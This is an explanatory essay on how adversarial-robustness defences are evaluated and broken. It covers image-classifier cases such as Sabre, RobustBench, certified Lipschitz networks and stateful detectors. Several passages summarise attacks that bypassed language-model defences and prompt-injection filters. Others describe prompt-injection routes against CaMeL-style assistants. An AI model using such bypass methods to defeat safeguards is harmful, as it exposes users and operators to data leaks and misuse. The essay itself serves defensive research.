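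Their alternative is to check whether the original attack can find a failure that is certain to exist. For each test picture, the procedure is:

1. Make randomly altered copies of the picture. Some lie well inside the budget $\epsilon$, at a distance below $\xi\epsilon$ for some $\xi$ less than 1, and others lie exactly at distance $\epsilon$.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to tell the inner copies (together with the original picture) from the edge copies.
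3. Check that the new classifier sorts all of them correctly. If it does, every edge copy is an adversarial example, because it is within the budget and gets a different label from the original.
4. Run the defence paper's own attack on the new classifier.

In a test by Zimmermann and colleagues, an attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images and clearly does better than random guessing. They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen peer-reviewed defences, and eleven of those evaluations failed.

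Two of those eleven defences had never been broken before. In one case, the attack found the planted failure only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues found that parts of the network that should have stayed fixed after training kept changing during the attack. After they corrected this and ran the attack for longer, it found the planted failure every time and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60% to at most 1%. In the other case, the attack had ignored the defence's detector, and a better attack reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

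The two evaluations that passed were faulty too. One pushed pictures away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one. The planted classifier never makes mistakes on unaltered pictures, so the test could not reveal this flaw. In the test of the other evaluation, the planted failures were too easy to find. Random guessing found them more than 75% of the time.

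Passing the test is therefore necessary, but it doesn't prove that an evaluation is good. Someone also has to tune the difficulty, since even a strong attack can fail a test that is too hard. The procedure needs a budget and a last layer that a researcher can retrain, so it does not carry over directly to a language model whose users may type anything. Still, authors could run it before submission, and a reviewer who saw a score of 4% could reject the evaluation without breaking the defence.

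### The grey image

In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted a defence called Sabre by Diallo and Patras. Sabre filters each picture before classifying it. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, a result Carlini could rule out without running any code.

If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then

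$$|x_i - 0.5| \le 0.5 \quad \text{for every pixel } i \text{ of every picture } x.$$

If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they can turn any MNIST digit into the same uniform grey image. If the classifier labels that image "7", the attack succeeds on every digit except 7. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10% when the ten digits are equally common. This ceiling does not apply at the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, because a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so the attacker cannot make them the same grey.

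Diallo and Patras replied that the ceiling was "theoretically sound" but did not guarantee that any attack method would find such changes. An attacker can make a grey rectangle without searching for it, so this reply might excuse only a weak search algorithm. The paper also reported that on a speech dataset Sabre was more accurate under attack (about 95%) than without one (84%). Diallo and Patras explained that the filter also removes noise from ordinary inputs. Carlini answered that leaving the input unchanged would then be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

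Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, goes on to describe four releases of Sabre's code, each of which failed:

- In the first, the evaluation code replaced a useful gradient with a poor estimate of it. Changing one line brought accuracy to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.
- Diallo and Patras then added a rounding step that the paper had not mentioned. Its gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. Working around it gave 100% attack success on CIFAR-10, though on a model that Carlini had trained. On MNIST the attack succeeded only 21% of the time, but an earlier study had reported 13% against rounding alone, so Sabre seemed to add nothing.
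- The third release, in late May 2024, rounded values to eight levels and appeared to be 90% accurate on CIFAR-10. With the rounding left out while the attack searched, accuracy fell to 0%.
- The fourth, on June 4, had no rounding at all. The standard attack now increased accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed its direction, and accuracy fell to 4%.

Diallo and Patras first told Carlini that the rounding was a necessary part of the defence, then said that the version without it matched the paper's experiments. Carlini points out that these statements cannot both be true.

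Part of the disagreement was about what the paper had claimed. Diallo and Patras took "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each picture, and they left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. They also considered attacks that don't use gradients outside their threat model. Carlini replied that any attacker who can compute a gradient can also ignore it. Diallo and Patras told Carlini privately that Sabre was only meant to resist the specific attacks in the paper. This would have been a very narrow claim, and the paper did not make it. It would also have restricted the attacker's method, which Carlini had warned against in 2020.

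The case is embarrassing for peer review because it took so little to spot the problem. Lack of time and expertise may explain why reviewers miss a subtle coding error, but the impossible accuracy was visible in a figure, and the 2019 evaluation guidelines had already stated the ceiling. Carlini gave those guidelines and images from the paper to GPT-4, a language model of the time, which identified both the impossible accuracy and the improvement under attack. (Carlini had told it which figure or paragraph to look at.)

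The same conference had accepted a paper with a similar error in 2023. That paper reported only about 30% attack success when the attacker could change each pixel by 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper on the error-correcting defence in the 2020 study reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, and presented the fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. These examples show that a paper can pass review at a leading conference without anyone comparing its numbers with a known maximum, though we can't tell from them how often reviewers make such mistakes, since Carlini went looking for bad papers.

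### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve recent language-model defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the papers that introduced them had mostly reported success rates near zero.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was output filtering, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. It uses ordinary software to check each response before the user sees it. The attacker was trying to extract secrets stored in the system, and software can presumably recognise a known secret much more easily than harmful advice. No empirical test can rule out that a better attacker would get through.

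Researchers have found similar problems elsewhere. In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct the private pictures it was trained on. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, from October 2026, reports that simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered substantially more private information from most defended models. The defences altered the gradients that attackers rely on, but their developers kept testing them with fixed attacks. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks also bypass a leading defence that adjusts a classifier's output scores to mislead attackers who can only send queries. That paper proposes a replacement, so its authors had an obvious interest in the result.

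Stronger attacks would not expose every faulty evaluation. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tests a guardrail, a protective filter around a language model, while keeping the attack, prompts, defence and judge the same. The guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four test conditions or in none, depending on which text the researchers put into one internal slot. A reviewer who asked only for adaptive attacks would miss this problem, which concerns what information the defence may use during scoring.

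### Which kind of strictness the record supports

Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues tested every defence under the threat model in its own paper. Sabre failed at the budgets used in its own paper. These failures were gaps in coverage within the scope each paper had set, so reviewers are right to insist on strong adaptive attacks, working code and some evidence that the attacks can find a failure when there is one.

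These failures are much weaker grounds for demanding coverage of all threat models. Tests on rotated pictures would not have revealed that Sabre's gradient pointed the wrong way. A reviewer in 2018 who insisted on every threat model would also have had to reject adversarial training, the best defence in that year's study by Athalye and colleagues, along with the seven that relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ changes gives only limited protection against other kinds. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists this as a weakness, but also counts adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks.

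Past failures give some support to testing across systems, at least on a second dataset. One of the ten detectors from 2017 looked for unusual statistical patterns in the pixels, and it worked on MNIST against an attacker who was unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner found that it relied mostly on the borders of the pictures, which are almost always pure black in MNIST and slightly brighter after an attack. An attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where pictures have no such border, the detector could not tell adversarial examples from ordinary pictures.

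## What counts as partial progress

The best defence in the 2018 re-tests, an adversarially trained model, kept 47% accuracy. A model that mislabels more than half its pictures under attack is hardly secure, but the robustness was real, and researchers have built on it since. Partial results come in at least five kinds:

| Kind of result | What a paper claims | What would refute it | What to measure |
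| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial robust accuracy | The model labels a certain share of pictures correctly under any attack within the budget | An attack within the budget that lowers accuracy below that share | Accuracy under the strongest known attacks |
| Proof within a small bound | No attack within the bound changes the label on given inputs | An error in the proof or the code | Certified accuracy at a stated radius |
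| Restricted threat model | The defence stops attackers who have only limited access | An attack that succeeds with that access | Attack success rate, queries or accounts used, false alarms |
| Protection by design | The system never takes certain actions, whatever the model outputs | A forbidden action that the system carries out | Tasks completed with and without the defence |
| Higher attack cost | A successful attack costs at least a certain amount | A cheaper attack | Money, time or queries per success |

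Of these claims, only partial robust accuracy implies that some attacks inside the threat model will succeed. The others can be true without exception because they cover less.

### Partial robust accuracy

Adversarial training is still the main way to get partial robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. Its best model for CIFAR-10 labels 93.68% of pictures correctly without an attack and 73.71% under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. A well-known adversarially trained model from 2018 reaches 44.04% in the same attack test. On harder datasets, the best accuracy under attack is 42.66% for CIFAR-100 and 59.68% for ImageNet, where the budget is half as large. These records may be out of date, since *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no models from after 2024 among the 98 CIFAR-10 entries for this budget of 8/255.

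The leaderboard tests every model with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, and also lists the lowest accuracy that any other attack has produced. The extra figure is necessary because AutoAttack alone would have put the second-ranked model first. That model adds a component to the leading model and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that worked around the new component reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

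*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, also restricts which defences can enter its leaderboard. It generally excludes defences that use randomness, give zero gradients, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. Croce and colleagues think a standard set of attacks can measure the robustness of the remaining defences fairly accurately.

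The protection offered by 73.71% accuracy depends on how much choice the attacker has. If the attacker needs one particular picture mislabelled, the model will still label it correctly about three times in four. If any of ten pictures will do, and the model's failures are independent, the attacker will get at least one wrong label about 95% of the time.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The 41 robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary model of the same architecture were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average. The RobustBench leader does better than most, but it still makes over twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best ordinary classifier, which is 99.5% accurate.

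The claim doesn't extend to other kinds of change. When Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to the pictures, an ordinary model scored 74% and three adversarially trained models scored between 22% and 39%. (Averaged over many kinds of corruption, adversarial training does help.)

Even within the budget, 100% robust accuracy may be the wrong target. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the leading model and fitted curves to the results of many smaller training runs. The curves predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computing power developers use. Matching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

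In one small study, people gave the original label to only around 90% of attacked pictures, because the attack had changed the rest so much that they no longer agreed with it. A model with 100% robust accuracy would have to give those remaining pictures labels that people reject.

### A proof within a small bound

Randomized smoothing has to classify many noisy copies of each picture, and its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Another family of certified defences avoids both problems by limiting how much the network can amplify a change in its input. If the input moves by a distance $d$, the output scores move by at most $Ld$, where $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant.

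Suppose the winning label's score is ahead of the runner-up's by $M$. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that the label cannot change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R = \frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ allows for one score falling while the other rises. With $L = 1$, a lead of 0.2 gives a radius of about 0.14, or 36/255.

Most ordinary image networks have a Lipschitz constant too, but its exact value is hard to find. The simple estimate multiplies the constants of all the layers. If each of 32 layers could stretch distances by up to 50%, the product would be over 400,000, and the certified radius would be too small to be useful.

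Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build every layer from operations that cannot stretch distances at all, such as rotations. Their largest network has two billion parameters. Their best results were:

| Dataset | $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
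| ImageNet | 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The 81.7% figure is higher than the RobustBench record of 73.71%, but it applies to much smaller changes to the image. Within an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 steps or 1,296 values by one step each, where a step is the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the attacker cannot change even half of them by one step. On RobustBench, the attacker can change all of them by eight steps.

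RobustBench lists a model from 2020 with a proof of robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255. The model is provably correct on 32.24% of test pictures under any such perturbation, and it gets 32.64% right under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy lies between these two figures. But it gets only 44.73% of pictures right without any attack.

Certified accuracy does not fall when someone invents a better attack, so progress is easier to recognise. On ImageNet at radius 1, Hu and colleagues raised it to 22.4%, from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz-based network. Randomized smoothing had already reached 37% in 2019, so the advance is mainly among methods whose guarantees are certain and quick to compute.

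The size of a certified bound matters at least as much as the existence of a proof. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which always comes with an exact certificate. If its scores are close together, the certified radius is tiny, so the proof guarantees very little.

The method does not transfer easily to language models because their attention layers, which let each word's representation depend on other words, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified attention layers with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the type of network behind most language models) certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

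### A restricted threat model

Many companies offer a classifier only as an online service. An attacker then cannot compute gradients directly and often has to search by sending pictures, typically thousands of slightly different versions of the same one. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting this pattern by storing past queries and comparing each new picture with the most similar stored ones. If they are too similar on average, the service flags a likely attack and can close the account.

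The defence is meant to catch only attackers who search for a picture that fools the classifier by repeatedly querying the service. An attacker who prepares the picture on a different model, or on a stolen copy of the classifier, can send just the finished picture and leave no pattern to detect. These gaps are large, but limiting the defence to query attacks is realistic because the company controls access to its service.

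To test the claim, a researcher would count how many times the detector catches an attacker per successful adversarial example, and how often it flags ordinary customers. Chen and colleagues also designed attacks, called query blinding, against their own idea. The attacker disguises each query, for example by transforming the picture, so that the queries look less alike but the answers still help the search.

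Feng and colleagues (2023) later beat newer defences of this type, including Blacklight and PIHA, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. These defences reject queries that look too similar to earlier ones. Their attack first sends test queries to learn what triggers a rejection, then adapts a standard search to avoid it. It raised success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with a reasonable number of queries.

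These attacks were breaks in the strict sense, because Feng and colleagues used only the access the threat model allows. Restricting the attacker made defence easier, but these systems still failed.

The defence may work better if the service closes an account at the first alarm instead of just rejecting the query. The attacker would then lose an account with each failed test query. The protection this gives depends on the price of new accounts, so the claim becomes one about how much an attack costs.

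### Protection by design

Developers can also let an attack fool the model and limit the damage. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, does this for assistant programs that read untrusted material such as emails. It works as follows:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short computer program to carry it out.
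2. A second language model reads the untrusted material and extracts information from it, but cannot take any action.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks this information against a security policy.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the meeting notes. An attacker who plants a sentence in the notes cannot add a step that forwards the whole inbox, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the notes. The planted sentence could still make the second model extract the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The policy check is meant to catch this by blocking the email if the recipient has no right to see the document.

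If the software and the policies are correct, untrusted text cannot change the program, and data goes only where the policies allow, even if the attacker completely controls the second model's output. A critic could therefore refute the guarantee only by getting the surrounding software to carry out a forbidden action, not by testing more prompts on the models.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for assistant programs, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. This is a reduction of about one-twelfth.

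Several attacks remain possible. A planted instruction can make the assistant summarise an email wrongly, because a false summary involves no forbidden action. An attacker may also learn a secret through a side channel, such as the number of times the program loads a web page. Someone also has to write the policies. Private data can leak if they are too loose, and if they are too strict, users may get so many approval requests that they stop reading them.

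In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to programs that operate a computer by looking at its screen. This is harder because the next step often depends on what the screen shows. In their system, a trusted model writes the whole plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it expects. The protected system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Planted text could not add steps to the plan, but a misleading button could still send the program down the wrong branch. The guarantee therefore protects less when the plan contains branches that could do harm.

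### Higher cost to the attacker

Defenders often pay for delay or expense instead of complete protection. The maker of a safe doesn't promise that nobody can open it, only that a burglar with certain tools will need a certain amount of time. If an attacker gains $G$ from a success, succeeds with probability $p$ and pays $c$ per attempt, attacking is worthwhile only if

$$pG > c$$

An attack is worthwhile only if the gain from success, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the cost of the attack. Lowering the success rate from 90% to 30% therefore has the same effect as tripling the cost. Either change will deter some attackers, though not those with a lot to gain.

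Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard. When they bypassed twelve language-model defences, they assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. They accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty if breaking it would take more computing than current technology can deliver. But they say a defence that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can beat in 24 hours should not count as secure on those grounds.

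The same paper is more favourable to detectors, the separate models that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tested, but call them "useful—but limited" because detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

These views are less opposed than they seem. A defence that takes a day of GPU time to break won't stop a criminal group that expects to steal millions, but most people wouldn't use that much computing time to make a chatbot swear. Such a defence is insecure by the standard of cryptography but may still prevent many attacks.

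A more serious problem is that an attacker may have to pay only once. Suppose it costs $1,000 to find a prompt that gets past a filter. If the prompt works on 10,000 users of the same product, the cost is ten cents per victim. If the attacker posts it online, other people can use it for free. A defence is more valuable if it forces a new search for each victim or lets the developer quickly block prompts that become known.

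The effort measured for a known attack is also only an upper bound, because somebody may find an easier one. GCG, a widely used automated attack on language models, makes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). But people in a contest run by Nasr and colleagues got past every defence they faced by trial and error. A paper that reported only GCG's query count could greatly overstate the effort an attacker needs.

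Researchers testing whether a defence makes attacks take more effort should therefore measure attack success at several levels of effort, with and without the defence, and include human attackers. If the defended model fails after a day, the defence has added 23 hours if the undefended model fails after an hour, but nothing if the undefended model also lasts a day. Nasr and colleagues leave open how efficient their attacks could become. Their results refute the near-zero attack success rates in most of the original papers, but provide much less evidence about whether the defences made attacks take more effort.

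### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Sometimes a defence turns out to have a small fraction of the robustness its paper claimed, and it is hard to say whether what remains is progress. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, the figures were about 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the existing records by roughly 5 and 9 percentage points.

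Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence gives the classifier several copies of a picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise and small shifts. It also collects predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because they had noticed that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, the intermediate layers' predictions mostly remain dog.

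A voting rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. For each class, it then takes one of the higher scores (the third-highest in the released code) instead of the average, so an attacker has to fool several layers.

The paper also reported that attacks on the model produced changes people could recognise, such as features of the animal the attacker wanted the model to predict. Earlier robust models had the same property, which seemed to suggest that the defence was not just masking its gradients.

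Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that it was. They first used the planted-failure test that Zimmermann and colleagues had developed. The original attack found the planted failures only 60% of the time, well below the 95% needed to pass. They then built stronger attacks from existing techniques, with these effects on robust accuracy:

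| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also searching on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result when combined with a second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

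Adversarial examples made for a version that averaged the layers instead of using CrossMax also fooled the full defence, lowering its accuracy by a further 21 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. This suggests that CrossMax had mostly made these examples harder to find.

Zhang and colleagues also give the CIFAR-100 results as attack success rates of at most 52% for AutoAttack and over 85% for their own adaptive attack. Those rates include the 36% of pictures that the model got wrong without any attack. AutoAttack caused errors on about a quarter of the pictures the model had originally got right, and the adaptive attack caused errors on nearly four-fifths of them.

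Fort found an error in the first version of the re-test. Each stage of the attack applied the 8/255 limit to changes from the previous stage's result, so the total change could be ten times larger than the defence's threat model allowed. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and added the second team's results. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

The corrected re-test used only 100 pictures from each dataset, and it could not cover the larger models or the adversarially trained versions because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. It therefore did not measure how far the claimed 78% and 51% would have fallen.

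An ordinary classifier's accuracy falls to 0% at this perturbation budget, so 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is some progress. That figure may not hold, because each addition to the attack lowered it and a further improvement might lower it again. The test also used only 100 images, so sampling error alone is about three percentage points.

The newer defence also compares poorly with adversarial training. The 2018 model on RobustBench is 44% accurate under attack and 87% accurate otherwise, which is four times the newer defence's robustness with less than two percentage points lower ordinary accuracy. The newer defence does save computation, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training typically requires nine times as much for each training step. A developer without enough computing power for that might prefer 11% accuracy under attack to none, but this is a much smaller advantage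 than the original paper claimed.

If someone showed that the multi-resolution input produces the remaining robustness without CrossMax, and that this robustness survives stronger attacks, that would be a small but real advance in partial robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also see value in the multi-resolution idea outside defence, for example in generating images and studying what models have learned. It can also produce adversarial images that fool other companies' models, which would be a contribution to attack research.

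## Whether partial defences add up

A defence that stops only some attacks would be worth more if developers could stack it with others. Suppose three filters screen the prompts sent to a language model, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. If all three miss the same attacks, the share is still 10%, and the second and third filters add nothing.

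Real filters probably fall somewhere in between. How much a stack lets through depends on how often each later filter misses the attacks that got past the earlier ones. If the first filter misses 10% of attacks, the second misses half of those, and the third misses 80% of the remainder, the stack lets through 10% × 50% × 80% = 4%. Someone who had tested each filter separately and assumed independence would have expected 0.1%.

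Stacking filters also adds false alarms. If each of three filters wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary prompts and these errors are independent, together they block almost 6%.

Even in the best case, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a probability of $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. The stack still helps, since an attacker needs 1,000 tries on average to get past it, compared with 10 for a single filter. But real tries are rarely independent, since attackers learn from their failures.

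### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining weak defences for image classifiers produces a strong one. They attacked three such combinations with full knowledge of each and measured how much they had to change an image, as an average $\ell_2$ distance.

The first, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the picture if the answers differ too much. The two copies should complement each other, because reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. Its inventors had reported 99.74% accuracy at telling adversarial pictures from ordinary ones when attackers were unaware of the defence.

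Warren He and colleagues evaded the combined defence on every picture they tried, and adding the second component to colour reduction gave little extra protection. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they had to change the pictures by an average distance of 4.76 to evade the combination, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone and 1.38 for no defence. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.60 for the combination and 0.95 for colour reduction alone. A picture that evades the combination should usually evade its parts too, so their attack on colour reduction alone had probably missed some smaller changes that would have worked.

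The second defence used one general classifier and a group of specialists, each trained on some of the ten digits, so that an attacker would struggle to fool all of them at once. An attack by He and colleagues made every relevant classifier agree on a wrong label of the attacker's choice, at a distance from the original image 81% greater than was needed to fool an ordinary classifier.

For the third, they combined three detectors that different groups had designed separately, and rejected a picture if any one of them objected. This raised the necessary distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18, which people still could not see. He and colleagues also made pictures to fool one detector at a time and checked how often these fooled the other two:

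| Detector the attack targeted | Fooled the separate classifier | Fooled the inner-layer classifier | Fooled the density test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifier trained to spot attacks | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Similar classifier that reads the network's inner layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density test on the last hidden layer | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The detectors' errors are clearly not independent. The density test catches less than a tenth of the attacker's pictures that fool either of the first two detectors. Pictures made to fool the density test fool the others only about a fifth of the time, which makes the detectors look more complementary. But the attacker chooses which detector to start with, and can search for pictures that fool all three together.

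He et al. used samples of only 100 test images, and the defences they combined were already known to be weak. Their results are good evidence against expecting a few weak defences to combine into a strong one, but they don't rule out every combination.

*ATHENA* (2020) defends the opposite hypothesis. It accepts that two or three weak defences are unlikely to handle every attacker, and proposes combining many diverse ones. For example, each defence can transform the training images in a different way and train its own classifier on the result. The classifiers then vote. This could work if an attacker cannot find a change that survives most of the transformations. The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence relied on a similar idea, but stronger attacks reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11%, so showing that a diverse ensemble resists existing attacks is not enough to show that it will resist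 stronger ones.

### Resisting several kinds of change

Another approach is to train a single model against several kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh warn in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither. If one resists noise and the other resists rotation, the attacker can always fool one of them, so the ensemble needs a way to tell which answer is right.

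Tramèr and Boneh proved that in one simple task, no model can resist both of two kinds of change to its input. The model must predict a label $y$, either +1 or −1, from one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue usually equals $y$. Each weak clue equals $\eta y$ plus random noise, where $\eta$ is small. With 10,000 weak clues and $\eta = 0.02$, the sign of their sum gives the right label about 98% of the time.

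- An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who can change every number by $2\eta$, here 0.04, cannot turn the strong clue from +1 into −1. But shifting all the weak clues by this amount makes them point to the wrong label.
- An $\ell_1$ attacker has a limit on the sum of all the changes. With a limit of 2, this attacker can reverse the strong clue, but can move the sum of the weak clues, which averages 200 in size, by no more than 2.

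A model that relies on the strong clue fails against the $\ell_1$ attacker, and one that relies on the weak clues fails against the $\ell_\infty$ attacker. Tramèr and Boneh showed that every possible model has an error rate of at least 50%, averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always guessing +1. They caution that tasks like this are much simpler than real data, so real classifiers may not face the same limit.

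The conflict was milder on real pictures. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker choose $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ noise for each picture. A model trained only against $\ell_\infty$ noise kept 16.4% accuracy, and one trained against both kept 61.1%. Without any conflict, the second model could have reached 66.2%, so the two protections mostly added up, with a loss of about five percentage points. In most of their experiments the loss was between five and ten points, and training time grew in proportion to the number of attack types.

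Results were worse on MNIST with three kinds of noise, where the best model kept only about 50% accuracy. The model had learned to mask its gradients during training, so it appeared to resist two of the three kinds without really doing so.

A model that resists each kind of change separately may also fail when an attacker mixes them, for example by using part of the permitted rotation and part of the permitted noise:

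| Dataset | Kinds of change | Accuracy if the attacker picks one kind per picture | Accuracy if the attacker mixes them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ noise; rotation and shifting | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ noise; rotation and shifting | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ noise; $\ell_1$ noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The mixed attacks use a scaled-down budget for each kind of attack, so the attacker isn't simply using more of everything. A developer who combined two true claims about noise and rotation would still have overestimated the model's accuracy on MNIST by 21 points.

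Robustness to small changes can also make a model ignore changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but robust models still classify it as a 3.

Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a particular image of a 3 as another digit. A model that gives the same label to every image within a distance larger than $\varepsilon^*$ of that 3 must mislabel the new digit, but a model that is robust only up to $\varepsilon^*$ can still fail on larger changes that leave the 3 readable. Both problems arise because pixel distance doesn't match human judgement. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that does match is as hard as solving the classification task.

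One MNIST model had a certified accuracy of 87% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4. It agreed with people on only 60% of pictures that an automated method had altered within that budget, and on 12% of pictures altered by hand, which is about chance. The certificate was still correct, because it only guaranteed agreement with the original labels. Even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to this kind of attack than ordinary models.

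This currently matters less for photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet picture took an $\ell_2$ change of 19, far more than 3, the largest radius at which Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy. If researchers certify much larger radii, they may face the same conflict.

### Defences that undermine one another

A developer may also need protection against quite different risks, such as adversarial examples, leaks of training data and theft of the model. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) tested 30 pairs of such defences on pictures of clothing and faces. They counted a pair as conflicting if, on at least one dataset, either defence worked less well than it did alone. Eight pairs conflicted, and adjusting the settings fixed only one of them.

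In one of these pairs, the developer first uses adversarial training and then prunes the model (deletes some of its parameters) to remove backdoors, which are hidden patterns that an attacker has trained the model to respond to. On the face images, pruning reduced robust accuracy from 37% to 0%. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the parameters responsible for backdoors overlap with those that adversarial training depends on.

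Other conflicts have a more obvious cause. Some developers plant a backdoor as a watermark, so they can later prove that somebody copied their model. A defence that removes backdoors also removes the watermark. On the clothing pictures, further training to remove backdoors reduced the watermark's success rate from almost 100% to 10%.

A common rule is that two defences are compatible if developers apply them at different stages (before, during or after training). This rule predicted none of the eight conflicts. Duddu and colleagues instead checked whether the later defence removes a weakness that the earlier one uses or overwrites the earlier one's changes, and correctly predicted compatibility for 27 of the 30 pairs.

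It is fairly encouraging that 22 pairs worked together, but Duddu and colleagues left out ten pairs in which both defences change the training process, and their own method predicts conflicts in those pairs. The 30 pairs therefore probably understate how often conflicts occur.

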